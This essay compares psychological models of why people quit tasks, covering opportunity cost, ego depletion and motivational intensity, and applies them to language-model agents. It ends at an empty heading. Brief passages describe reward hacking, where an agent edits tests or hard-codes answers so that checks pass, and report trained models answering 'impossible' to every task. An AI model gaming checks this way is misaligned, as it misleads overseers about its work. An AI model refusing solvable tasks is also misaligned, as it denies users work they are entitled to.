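# When people quit tasks: effort, opportunity-cost and sunk-cost models, and what they predict for language-model agents

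## The decision to continue, quit or take a shortcut

Persistence is continuing to work on a task. Quitting is stopping before the task is solved and admitting that it is unsolved. Psychologists and economists have built several models of what makes a person quit, and AI developers now face a similar question about their systems.

A person might be shown a row of scrambled letters on a screen without being told that they form no word. Similarly, a language-model agent might have to repair some code until a test passes, but the test keeps failing. Such an agent is a program in which a language model, a system that reads and writes text, works through a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results.

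A person solving anagrams and a coding agent trying to make a test pass have the same four options. They can persist. They can quit, as when the person presses the button for the next anagram or the agent stops and reports that the test still fails. They can switch to a low-effort strategy, a permitted but less demanding way of doing the task that usually gives a worse result. For example, the person stops working through the letter orders and looks at the letters, waiting for a word to appear, or the agent writes a slow, simple function where a fast one would have been better. Or they can take a shortcut, which means meeting the stated measure of success without doing the task as intended. The person might write down an invented word, and the agent might edit the test or write code that returns the right answer only for the test's inputs. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The border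 between a low-effort strategy and a shortcut isn't always sharp, because it depends on what the person who set the task would accept.

### A baseline rule

The simplest economic account of the choice is a comparison that the worker makes before each new attempt. Continue while

pR − c > O

Here p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and R is the reward for success. The effort cost, c, is what the attempt takes from the worker, whether or not it succeeds and regardless of what else she could be doing. O is the value of the outside option, which is what she could do if she quit, such as starting the next anagram, using her phone or going home. She gives up that option by staying, so O is also the opportunity cost of staying.

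Failure alone can be enough to make someone quit under this rule, because failure is evidence about p. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the anagram has a solution within her reach, and that if it has, each attempt has a 30% chance of finding it. After n failures, Bayes' rule puts the probability that there is a solution at

0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1)

and p is 0.3 times that. It starts at 27%. If success is worth ten points and c and O are half a point each, she needs p to be above 10%. After eight failures p is 10.2%, after nine it is 8.0%, and she quits. Raise O to one point and she quits after the seventh failure; set it to zero and she goes on to the eleventh. (The numbers are only an illustration.) Three people with identical beliefs and an identical dislike of the work would get three different persistence scores on the same puzzle. Someone certain that a solution exists would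 never lower p, and would never stop.

The rule also covers the other two responses if each way of working has its own p, R and c. A low-effort strategy has a smaller c and usually a smaller p or R. A shortcut can have a p close to one and a c close to zero, in which case the only reasons to avoid it are the risk of discovery and whatever the worker loses by not really solving the problem.

We need not assume that people do this arithmetic in their heads, but some evidence suggests that they decide as they go. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* reports that people did not entirely plan the length of an effort in advance but adjusted it along the way, as if to keep an accumulating cost signal within set bounds.

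Each family of models stresses one term of the rule or adds something to it:

- Opportunity-cost theorists stress O: Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that the feeling of effort is the felt output of a comparison between the present task and the next-best use of the same mental machinery.
- In motivational intensity theory c follows difficulty, so that effort climbs with the demands of the task until they pass potential motivation, the most effort that success is worth to the person, and then collapses.
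- Theories of compensatory control add a choice about c, since a tired worker can strain to hold performance up or can let the standard slip and work less.
- Search theorists put a stopping rule in place of the one-step comparison, a rule for when to end a search given what it has turned up so far, for instance on reaching an aspiration level, the outcome that the searcher treats as good enough.
- Psychologists who study expectancy and self-efficacy stress p as the worker believes it to be, and her belief that she can carry out the actions the task needs.
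- Research on sunk costs adds a quantity that the rule leaves out on purpose, the time, money or effort already spent and beyond recovery.
- Goal-gradient researchers add distance, because effort or speed often rises as the goal gets nearer.

The rule is not quite neutral between these families. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* sorts accounts of why people stop or reduce their effort by the limit they propose, which may be energy, the pull of more pleasant tasks, or an information-processing bottleneck. It adds a fourth limit, the progressive weakening of the processing units with time on task. The pull of other tasks belongs in O and the other limits belong in c. But if Kurzban and colleagues are right, much of what a worker would report as c is actually O, and a rule with both terms may count it twice.

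### How researchers measure quitting in people

The most direct measure of persistence is how long someone works on a task before quitting. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, Steimke, Stelzel and colleagues (2016) gave 116 people four solvable anagrams of increasing complexity and then one with no solution. Participants could work for as long as they liked, and their score was the time they spent on the first anagram they failed to solve, up to 15 minutes. The mean was 5 minutes 55 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes 23 seconds. Only 44 people solved all four solvable anagrams. The other 72 were scored on an anagram that had a solution they couldn't find, so the score mixes persistence with skill at anagrams.

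A single trial also gives no way to check whether the score is reliable, and in this sample the score had no relation to self-reported self-control (r = −0.06). *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans* (Määttänen, Makkonen and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses the reliability problem. Its 54 participants attempted several impossible anagrams mixed in with solvable ones, and time on the first impossible anagram correlated at about 0.70 with time on the second and on the third. People were therefore fairly consistent from one anagram to the next, but they were less consistent across tasks. The same participants also held a hand in ice water, squeezed a grip, worked on verbal puzzles, tried to thread a needle with too thick a thread and watched a video in which almost nothing happened. Two factors, one physical and one mental, accounted for 37.3% of the variance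 in times, and the anagrams loaded only weakly on the mental one. Anagram time seems to be a stable measure of how long a person persists at anagrams, but only a weak measure of how persistent that person is in general.

It is also unclear what the minutes measure. Steimke and colleagues took them as a measure of self-control. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* used minutes spent on an unsolvable tracing puzzle to measure executive function, the mental control of attention and action. The experimenter first completed a solvable puzzle in front of the participant, to make the unsolvable one look possible, then left the room and waited up to 30 minutes for the participant to ring a bell. In the terms of the rule, that demonstration raises p, so a long time on the puzzle may reflect hope of solving it, partly created by the experimenter.

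Persistence may also show obedience. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes trying to find a task so pointless that people would soon quit. The experimenter gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, took his watch and said only that he would return eventually. People were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a second version, after finishing each sheet, people read a card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They still tended to continue for several hours. When asked afterwards, they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal pilots with three or four people in a group, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But they make it hard to treat time spent on a laboratory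 task as a plain measure of interest in it, since part of R may be the wish to be a good subject.

The participant may also have nothing else to do, which in the rule means a low O. In one experiment in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, participants had a known amount of time to divide among three problems, so time spent on one was lost to the others. For the first time in that series of experiments, quitting was the most frequent outcome on every problem. On the unsolvable problem, 54% quit and 46% used up all their trials, a gap that chance could explain, while 60% quit the solvable one. This fits a rise in O, but the time limit also added pressure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of O. In *Persistence at a difficult task with alternative task of intermediate difficulty*, Feather specified what participants gave up by persisting. He had 60 men fail repeatedly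 at an insoluble task that he presented as very difficult, and let them switch whenever they wished to a similar task that he described as intermediate.

Other researchers let people choose freely between tasks, without a clock. In the demand selection task, participants repeatedly choose between two options on a screen. The rule for answering changes on 90% of trials for one option and 10% for the other, and participants aren't told which is which. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, people picked the less demanding option 65% of the time. They were also slightly more accurate on it (95% against 93%), so someone who dislikes mistakes has a reason to prefer it even if she doesn't mind effort. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took each person's skill into account and found that people were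 largely indifferent between two similar levels of demand. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, some participants sometimes picked the harder task, especially when the possible reward went up.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured c more exactly, as the amount of money people will give up to avoid a harder task. A participant might choose between $2 for a demanding memory task and $1 for an easy one. The offer for the easy task then goes up or down after each choice until she has almost no preference between the two. If that happens at $1.40, the extra effort costs her 60 cents.

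The results of these methods do not agree, which suggests that they measure different things. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) compared the demand selection task, the pricing method and a set of reasoning problems in six studies with 663 people, and found no correlation as high as 0.1 between any two of them. The pricing method was stable, with a correlation of about 0.80 between sessions in a small sample. The correlation for demand selection was only 0.54, and a preference for one colour or one side of the screen can affect choices in that task. Both methods offer a choice between two kinds of work, with no option to stop, so they come closer to measuring a preference for low-effort strategies than a tendency to quit.

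Sunk-cost studies often require no work from participants. The experimenter describes a half-finished project, states how much has already been spent and asks whether to invest the rest. Such questions are cheap to run and easy to vary, but participants don't get tired or lose money, and their answers may only show what they think a sensible person would say. The answers may also depend on reasoning ability. One of the six studies by Mækelæ and colleagues included a sunk-cost problem among 18 reasoning problems, scored for correct answers, and the total score correlated at 0.50 with working memory. Because this correlation is for the whole set, it only hints that performance on the sunk-cost problem is related to working memory.

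Physiological measures such as heart rate and blood pressure don't rely on what people say or choose, but they respond to more than effort. Määttänen and colleagues recorded the interval between heartbeats in all six of their tasks. The intervals correlated above 0.9 between the less physically demanding tasks, and the researchers suggest that they mostly reflect a person's general reactivity to stress rather than anything specific to a task. People with slower heart rates lasted longer in the ice water and on the grip task, but heart rate was unrelated to time spent on the verbal puzzles and the needle task. Even a clean measure of effort would not show when a person will decide to quit, because she can be straining hardest just before she stops.

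### What a language-model agent is

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. As *RocketSmith* (2026) describes, the model samples one token at a time from a probability distribution, adds it to the text so far and repeats. To turn the model into an agent, developers add tools, such as a search engine or a command that runs a test, and a harness, the program that carries out the tool calls and feeds back the results.

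The agent then works in turns. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defines a turn as a thought and an action, both written by the model. The action is either a tool call, whose result the harness appends to the text, or a finish action, which ends the episode and returns a final answer. For the agent with the failing test, a turn might be one edit to the code, or one run of the test and the resulting error message. Under this definition, the finish action is the same whether the agent has solved the problem, gives up or falsely claims success, so a researcher has to read the answer and check the work to tell whether the agent quit.

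All of this has to fit in the context window, the amount of text that the model can take in at once. Recent frontier models have windows of 128,000 to more than a million tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for a 128,000-token window: up to 4,000 tokens for standing instructions, 8,000 for tool descriptions, 16,000 for retrieved documents and 8,000 kept free for output. That leaves at least 92,000 for the history of the work. If every round of editing and testing adds 4,000 tokens, the window is full after 23 rounds, and the harness must summarise or cut the history. The agent may then lose the record of its early failures, and with it the evidence that should lower p, whereas the person with the anagram more or less remembers that she has failed many times.

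Most agents also have a limited budget of turns, tokens or money. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), every tool call has a price and total spending has a hard limit. Whether the agent itself bears that cost, or only whoever pays the bill, is a separate question. Some developers tell the agent how much of its budget it has used. One prompt in *BAGEN* (2026) gives the number of turns completed, the tokens used in each and the total within which the agent must finish. Other developers only cap the number of turns. Without a cap, an agent can loop forever, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists among the common failures. A run that ends at the cap is not a case of quitting, just as a participant who is still working when the experimenter's 15 minutes run out has not quit.

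The last factor is training by reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the model chooses actions, the environment responds with a new state and a reward, and training adjusts the model to earn more reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one. An honest admission of failure then earns the same reward as a wrong answer, and any route that passes the check earns full reward, including one the developers never intended. Training can also make models give up too readily. When *BAGEN* used reinforcement learning from scratch to teach models to estimate the budget a task would still need, the models ended up answering "impossible" every time.

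## Effort as the cost of not doing something else

Seeing a room takes an enormous amount of processing but feels effortless, while adding up a column of figures feels like work. This is hard to explain if effort is simply the amount of processing. Kurzban and colleagues instead explain effort by what else the same mental systems could be doing. The systems that process vision can't do anything else, so a person gives up nothing by using them to see.

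### The model step by step

Some mental processes, especially those behind executive function, can serve only a limited number of tasks at a time. Someone who uses them on an anagram can't also use them to plan her weekend or follow a conversation, so the anagram has an opportunity cost. According to the opportunity-cost model, her mind estimates this cost and weighs it against the value of working on the anagram. She experiences the result as a feeling of effort, which is unpleasant enough to push her to give the anagram less attention. She may then slow down, make more mistakes or quit.

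Suppose a task takes up a share s of a person's limited capacity, and the whole of that capacity would be worth v per minute to her in its best other use. The opportunity cost of the task is then s × v per minute. (The symbols and numbers here are only illustrative.) If a hard anagram takes up 90% of her capacity and an easy one 30%, and v is 4 because her phone is on the desk, the opportunity cost is 3.6 per minute for the hard anagram and 1.2 for the easy one. If the phone is taken away and her best alternative is daydreaming, worth 1 per minute, the opportunity cost of the hard anagram falls to 0.9, which is less than that of the easy one when the phone was there.

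The main prediction is that the same task should feel harder, and people should quit it sooner, when something better is available. The effort cost c in the baseline rule then rises and falls with the value of the alternatives. Difficulty still matters, but only because harder work leaves less capacity for anything else. *Feeling the force* applies this reasoning to memory tasks. Daydreaming is rewarding and always available, and a demanding version of the task interferes with it more than an easy version does. Similarly, if the reward for a long session is fixed in advance, the balance of cost and reward steadily worsens with time on the task, so people should feel more tired and withdraw effort even though they have not run out of any mental resource.

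### Willpower as a resource that runs down

Kurzban and colleagues wanted to replace the view that self-control draws on a limited supply. In the best-known experiment behind that view, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) put 67 hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some students ate cookies, others had to leave the cookies alone and eat radishes, and a control group had no food. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or retracing a line, which the figures made impossible. The radish group quit after about 8 minutes, the cookie group after about 19 and the control group after about 21. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting the cookies had used up something people needed to persist with the puzzle, and they called the resulting state ego depletion.

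Later experiments mostly kept the two stages. In the usual design, as described in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021), some participants first do a task that demands self-control while the rest do one that doesn't. Everyone then does a different task that demands self-control.

The opportunity-cost model can also explain the radish result. Someone who has just done an unpleasant chore for an experimenter may think less of the next chore, or more of leaving, without having lost any resource. The two views differ on what should happen when the reward changes. Schüttengruber and Freund (2022) point out in *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* that people who have gone through a typical depletion procedure can carry on if they have an incentive, which is odd if the resource has run out. A defender of the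 depletion view can answer that people conserve a shrinking resource and use more of it when the reward is good enough. But this version is hard to distinguish from the opportunity-cost model, because both predict more effort for a better reward.

All of this assumes that depletion is a real effect. An early meta-analysis of 198 comparisons found a medium-sized effect. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that Carter and McCullough then found substantial evidence that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. When they corrected for this with one standard method, the effect disappeared and even changed sign.

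Researchers then ran large preregistered replications, fixing their design and analysis in advance. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) ran one procedure in 23 laboratories with a final sample of 2,141 people, as Discover Magazine reported in *The end of ego depletion theory*. Participants first pressed a key when they saw words with the letter e, and in the demanding version they had to follow a more complicated rule about when to hold back. They then did a task with conflicting digits. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations (d = 0.04), which Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) describe as indistinguishable from zero in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*.

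Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 participants across 36 laboratories, each of which ran one of two procedures. They found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. With an effect of that size, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random control about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The data were four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of an effect of around 0.30.

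The question isn't fully settled. In exploratory analyses, Vohs and colleagues found the two hypotheses about equally likely, and depletion seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. A separate replication with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories found a small but significant effect (d = 0.10). Englert and Bertrams count the 2021 test as evidence neither for nor against depletion. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that resisting cookies for a few minutes cuts persistence by more than half.

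Another explanation of depletion has lost support. Schüttengruber and Freund cite evidence that people show fewer signs of exhaustion when they believe willpower is unlimited. In the 2021 data, beliefs about willpower did not change the size of the depletion effect.

These failures weaken the resource view most, but they give little support to the opportunity-cost model. Kurzban and colleagues proposed it partly as a better explanation of why performance falls after effort, and if performance on a new task hardly falls, there is less to explain. Fatigue within one long task is a separate issue, which depends on how people change strategy as they tire. The model needs support from experiments that vary what else people could be doing.

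### A cost that stays the same whatever else is on offer

Effort might also be costly in itself. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) make this assumption in their theory of the expected value of control, where control is the deliberate direction of attention and action. A control signal, as *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* explains, has an identity, which is the task to work on, and an intensity, which is how hard to work on it. People choose the signal with the highest value of

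EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the cost rises with intensity. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* gives a version for tasks with right and wrong answers:

U(f) = V₁P(f) + V₀(1 − P(f)) − ηf

Here f is the amount of control, P(f) the believed chance of a right answer, V₁ and V₀ the values of a right and a wrong answer, and η the cost of each unit of control. Because P depends on f, it matters how much people think trying harder will help. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies in which participants performed best when they expected both a higher reward and a closer link between effort and success.

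An example shows how an intrinsic cost of effort differs from an opportunity cost. Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, that P(f) is 1 − e⁻ᶠ, and that η is 1. Her best f is then 2.3, which gets 90% of the answers right and leaves her with 6.7 after subtracting the cost of her effort. If that cost is intrinsic, an alternative worth 5 doesn't change η, so she stays and works as hard as before. She would leave for an alternative worth 7. If the cost is an opportunity cost, η rises as the alternative improves. If η reaches 2, her best f drops to 1.6 and her accuracy to 80%, and the task feels harder while she is still doing it. Better alternatives should therefore change only which task people choose if the cost is intrinsic, but also how well they do the task and how it feels if it is an opportunity cost.

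In *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control*, one of 30 commentaries on the 2013 article, Kool and Botvinick argued that cognitive control has an intrinsic cost. Westbrook and colleagues' pricing experiments seem to support them, because people gave up more money to avoid heavier memory loads, even when time on task was held constant. A defender of the opportunity-cost model can reply that a heavier load leaves less room for daydreaming, so the opportunity cost can rise even if the time doesn't. *Cognitive Control*, a 2024 review, says that why some tasks feel more effortful than others is still under investigation, and presents opportunity cost as one interpretation.

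### Changing the alternatives

In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) measured choices, accuracy and ratings while varying the alternative to each task. Each participant, a psychology student, made 60 choices between two of three tasks, 20 for each pair. In Add-1, students saw four digits, one per second, and typed each digit plus one, so that 3 7 1 9 became 4 8 2 0. Add-3 was the same, except that they added three. In the third task, they looked at the words "do nothing" for ten seconds. No choice earned a reward or shortened the session.

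One group of students (49 after exclusions) took part online, on their own computers. The other group (51 after exclusions) handed their phones to the experimenter and sat alone in a laboratory room that contained only a computer.

The students' choices matched what opportunity-cost models predict. They chose Add-3 more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was Add-1. The odds of choosing the harder option were also 2.55 times as high in the bare laboratory room as online. At that ratio, a student who would choose it 40% of the time online would choose it about 63% of the time in the laboratory.

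The online students evidently had other things to do. Thirteen of the original 70 admitted to doing something else during the experiment, against one of 56 in the laboratory. Embrey and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, along with students whose accuracy was very low. The excluded students tended to rate the adding tasks as more boring and more demanding. That fits the model, but people who already find a task dull are also more likely to turn to something else. The comparison between home and laboratory is weakened by the lack of random assignment, since the online version ran in March and April and the laboratory version in June. Students in a laboratory may also be more obliging, like the people who kept adding up Orne's random digits.

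The other measures support the model less well. Accuracy on the adding tasks did not change with the alternative, and neither did the online ratings of how demanding each task was. The laboratory ratings did change, but for Add-3 they moved opposite to the model's prediction. The students' choices show that doing nothing was a less attractive alternative to Add-3 than Add-1 was, so Add-3 should have felt easier when the alternative was doing nothing, but the students rated it as more demanding. This was probably a contrast effect, since almost anything seems demanding next to doing nothing. Ratings of demand may also not capture how effortful a task felt.

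The alternatives changed what people chose but not how well they did it, which is mostly what we would expect if effort had an intrinsic cost. I would not rely much on the accuracy result, though.

The model is about how other activities draw people away while they work, but this experiment varied those activities mainly at the moment of choice. Once a student had picked a task, they could not switch until the trial ended a few seconds later, and adding three to a digit is not easy to do with less effort.

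The results are also hard to explain if effort is the only cost, because people offered no reward should then always choose to do nothing, and they did not always do so. Boredom must also be a cost. Embrey and colleagues describe a proposal by Agrawal and colleagues that accounts for both costs. It treats effort as a signal that rest would be worth more than carrying on, and boredom as a signal that better activities may be available. In another of the 2013 commentaries, *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, Charney objected that an opportunity-cost account does not allow for tasks that are tedious in themselves. The laboratory ratings partly counter his objection, since students found Add-1 less boring when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was Add-3.

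Other researchers vary the rate of reward. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* reports experiments in which participants caught fish for money. The experiments varied the price of fish and the exchange rate, so that ¥3,000 was worth £4.00 in a rich environment and £0.50 in a poor one. Participants started their actions sooner when the price was higher and when the environment was rich, both in the laboratory and online.

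*What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains the reasoning behind this prediction. If someone earns an average reward of R̄ per second, an action that takes τ seconds has an opportunity cost of τR̄. Suppose hurrying also has a cost, a/τ. The total, a/τ + τR̄, is lowest when τ = √(a/R̄), so if the reward rate quadruples, she should take half as long.

Here a higher opportunity cost makes people work harder, which looks like the reverse of what Kurzban and colleagues predict. The difference lies in how a person reaches the better option. The fisher gets to her next reward by finishing what she is doing, so she hurries. The person with the anagram gets to her phone by dropping the anagram, so she quits. The fishing experiments measured speed and not felt effort or quitting, and they support the general idea that people keep track of what their time is worth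 more than they support the opportunity-cost model of effort. (Biologists use a similar reward rate to predict when a foraging animal will leave a patch of food.)

### Whether effort is unpleasant in itself

Both theories treat effort as something people would rather avoid. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) tested whether it feels bad. They pooled 170 studies covering 4,670 people, 358 tasks and 29 countries. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task for effort, frustration and other kinds of load. More effort was strongly associated with more negative feeling. Of 15 task and sample characteristics, only region made a significant difference, with effort feeling somewhat less aversive in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America.

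David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive. If "inherently" means that effort would feel bad whatever else a person could be doing, the data can't establish that. Kurzban and colleagues also expect effort to feel bad, because they think the unpleasantness makes people switch tasks. Both theories predict a strong link between effort and bad feeling, so only studies that vary what else people could be doing would separate them.

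David and colleagues also ask why, given this finding, millions of people play chess. Perhaps the rewards of the game outweigh the unpleasantness of the effort. Experience may also change how strongly effort deters people. In one experiment they describe, five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times to earn a reward, while another five had to do so only once. The first group later put more effort into pressing a lever. This shows that their behaviour changed, but it does not show that effort felt any different to them.

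*Mental effort and discomfort* raises a more specific problem for the opportunity-cost model. During a demanding memory task, changes in rated effort and changes in discomfort correlated at 0.46, but effort ratings tended to fall over the task while discomfort rose. Discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task, and effort ratings did not. If the feeling of effort drives people away from a task, effort ratings should have been the better predictor. A possible explanation is that participants rated how much effort the task required, which is partly a judgement about the task, and that their discomfort was closer to the feeling the model describes.

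### Costs that nobody feels as effort

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, argue that effort can't be a signal of cost at all. They imagine someone who makes herself read a difficult book for her book club instead of watching television. The book is worth 10 to her and television 5, and at first the reading is an effort. Half an hour later she is enjoying the book, which is now worth 15, and reading no longer feels like an effort, although television is still worth 5. Felt effort must therefore depend on the value of the alternative relative to that of the present activity, not on the value of the alternative alone. Holton and Holton accept that this is what Kurzban and colleagues hold.

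They then imagine someone cycling up a steep hill to a party. On the way she hears that good friends will be there, and then that Beyoncé has turned up, which raises the party's value from 10 to 15 to 1,000. If effort were relative, the hill should now feel effortless, but it doesn't. A cost theorist therefore needs relative costs to explain the book and absolute costs to explain the hill, and loses the single account of effort that made the theory attractive.

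Kurzban and colleagues could set aside the hill example, because their model concerns mental effort and aching legs may well have a cost of their own. But a similar case arises with mental work. Someone offered a fortune to multiply two four-digit numbers in her head will still find it hard. The best reply is probably that a large reward makes her commit more of her capacity to the task, which raises s, so effort can stay high even though the alternatives now look poor. Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that effort simply fades as a task becomes more worthwhile.

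Holton and Holton also object that many costs affect what people do without feeling like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing his homework will face an angry teacher tomorrow, but watching television takes no effort, whereas doing the homework takes effort when it means missing a good programme. Calling effort a signal of cost doesn't explain which costs people feel as effort. The model partly answers this objection, because it counts only the cost of tying up executive function, which watching television hardly uses.

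Their example of a heated argument is harder to answer. Someone quarrelling with her partner has to think fast, and she may know that she has better things to do. Yet carrying on feels effortless, and stopping takes effort. A defender of the model has to say that the estimate that produces the feeling of effort differs from her considered opinion, and that anger inflates the value of the next retort. That may be true, but unless someone can measure the estimate separately from the feeling, a defender can make the model fit any case.

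Holton and Holton's own view is that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal that pushes them towards some behaviour, such as pain, hunger, boredom or frustration. Someone struggling with a software problem feels effort as long as she resists the urge to turn away. Once she shuts the laptop, she is still frustrated but no longer feels effort. The view also fits the quarrel, where she would have to resist her anger. But this account also has a gap, because not every push takes effort to resist. Someone who turns left out of habit, then remembers that she is going to a bar in the other direction, turns round without effort. Holton and Holton admit that a full list of the signals that take effort to resist will need more research.

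Their theory differs from the opportunity-cost model on what effort is, but both predict that the phone on the desk makes the anagram harder to stay with. Their theory predicts this because they count temptation by a better alternative among the signals that take effort to resist.

Gendolla and Richter raise an objection that does bear on the prediction in their commentary, *Opportunity cost calculations only determine justified effort*. They argue that when people know how difficult a task is, its difficulty determines how hard they work, and the value of the alternatives affects only the most effort they are willing to make. The students in Embrey's study had practised every task and knew how hard each one was, and their accuracy stayed the same whichever alternatives were available.

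## Effort that rises with difficulty and then collapses

Gendolla and Richter's objection comes from motivational intensity theory, which Jack Brehm and his colleagues developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Intensity of Motivation*, Brehm and Self (1989) assume that people conserve energy. They predict that someone solving an anagram will put in only as much effort as it needs, however much she wants to solve it. She will try harder as the anagrams get harder, until she thinks that she can't solve them or that solving them isn't worth the effort. Her effort will then collapse, because any more would be wasted.

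Effort here means how hard someone is working at a given moment, which may differ from how hard the work feels. Brehm and Self illustrate this with 100 pounds of books, which a person can move one book at a time or all at once. The theory is therefore about how hard people work more than how long they persist. It is relevant to quitting because someone who makes no effort has in effect quit, even if she stays in her seat until the experiment ends.

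### Potential motivation

Potential motivation is the most effort that success is worth to a person. Brehm and Self treat it as the product of how strong her need is, how much she values the outcome, and how likely she thinks it is that doing the task properly will bring that outcome. This likelihood is separate from her chance of being able to do the task. A student may be sure that she can finish an essay and still doubt that it will get her the grade she wants.

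If a task needs effort D, potential motivation is M and the most effort she is capable of is K, the theory says that her effort will be

E = D if D ≤ M and D ≤ K; otherwise E = 0

Suppose the most effort a person can put into an anagram, K, is 10 arbitrary units, and solving it is worth 4 units of effort to her for a small prize and 8 for a large one. If the anagram needs 3 units, she puts in 3 for either prize. If it needs 6, she doesn't try for the small prize but puts in 6 units for the large one. If it needs 9, she doesn't try for either prize, although she could solve it. If it needs 12, no prize would make her try. The large prize raises the point at which she gives up from 4 units to 8, but it doesn't make her work harder on easy anagrams.

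In the baseline rule, c would be the effort the task needs, and M would be the expected reward minus the outside option, pR − O. A phone on the desk might lower M from 8 to 5. The solver would then drop an anagram that needs an effort of 6 but work as before on one that needs 3. Kurzban and colleagues would expect the phone to make even the easy anagram feel harder.

These predictions hold only if she knows how difficult the task is and can't choose her own standard. If she doesn't know how hard it is, or is told to do as much as she can, her effort should rise to M. Long persistence at an unsolvable anagram therefore doesn't contradict the theory if she doesn't know it is unsolvable.

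### Measuring effort from the heart

Most tests of the theory measure how the heart and blood vessels respond to a task. Participants sit quietly and then work, often for about five minutes, while researchers measure the change from rest. Many studies use systolic blood pressure, the highest pressure in the arteries between two heartbeats. Gendolla (2025), in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, prefers the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical excitation of the heart's left ventricle and the opening of the valve that lets blood out. This period lasts about 100 milliseconds at rest and gets shorter as the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, makes the heart contract more forcefully. Blood pressure and heart rate are less direct measures because blood pressure also depends on resistance in the vessels, and heart rate also depends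 on nerves that slow the heart.

In an early experiment that Brehm and Self describe, participants had to release a telegraph key quickly after a tone to avoid an electric shock. One group had 400 milliseconds, an easy limit that they met on 671 of 680 trials. A second group had 200 milliseconds and met the limit on only 30 of 646 trials. A third group had to respond as fast as they could and then get faster on every trial. Heart rate and systolic blood pressure rose most in this third group, as the theory predicts.

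A similar experiment used a reward of 20 cents for each success instead of the threat of a shock. Blood pressure was again lower when the task was impossible, but it was as high for the easy task as for the difficult one. About half of the people given the easy task said they had tried their hardest throughout, which we would not expect if people conserve energy.

Wright, Contrada and Patane measured the response just before the task began. They promised participants a pen for memorising 2, 6 or 20 nonsense syllables in two minutes, and told the 20-syllable group that most people could not do it. That group rated their chances at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 10. Systolic pressure rose most in people about to memorise six syllables, but heart rate and diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between beats, did not differ between the groups. *The Intensity Side of Volition*, by Brinkmann, Richter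 and Gendolla, describes a later experiment in which participants did a short-term memory task at one of four levels of difficulty. The pre-ejection period shortened and systolic pressure rose as the task got harder, until the items appeared too fast for anyone to respond correctly.

Biner tested whether a more valuable prize changes the difficulty at which people give up. He offered either a dollar or a record album for memorising 3, 8 or 45 nonsense syllables, and asked people how attractive the prize was, because the theory also says that a goal looks more attractive when people are preparing to work for it. The dollar looked most attractive at 8 syllables and lost its appeal at 45, while the record kept its appeal at 45. This fits the theory, but ratings of a prize are only indirect evidence of effort. Also, if people had been ready to work harder for the record at 45 syllables than at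 8, they should have rated it higher at 45.

Gendolla's research on mood provides a more demanding test. He and his colleagues used videos, music or memories to make people happy or sad before giving them a mental task. Systolic blood pressure rose more in sad people on easy tasks and more in happy people on difficult ones. When success was obviously impossible, the response was low in both moods. The theory can explain the reversal between easy and difficult tasks if a sad mood makes every task look harder, so that sad people work harder on easy tasks but give up sooner as difficulty rises. If sadness just reduced effort, sad people would not have worked harder on the easy tasks.

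*A well-powered test of task difficulty effects on cardiovascular indicators* (2026) re-examines the link between difficulty and effort. According to the summary in Synapse Social's *Does a difficult memory span task increase cardiovascular reactivity*, the study compared easy and difficult memory tasks in 114 young adults and supported the pre-ejection period as a measure of effort. The comparison is relevant to whether effort rises with difficulty, but it doesn't show what happens when a task is impossible.

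### The handgrip experiments

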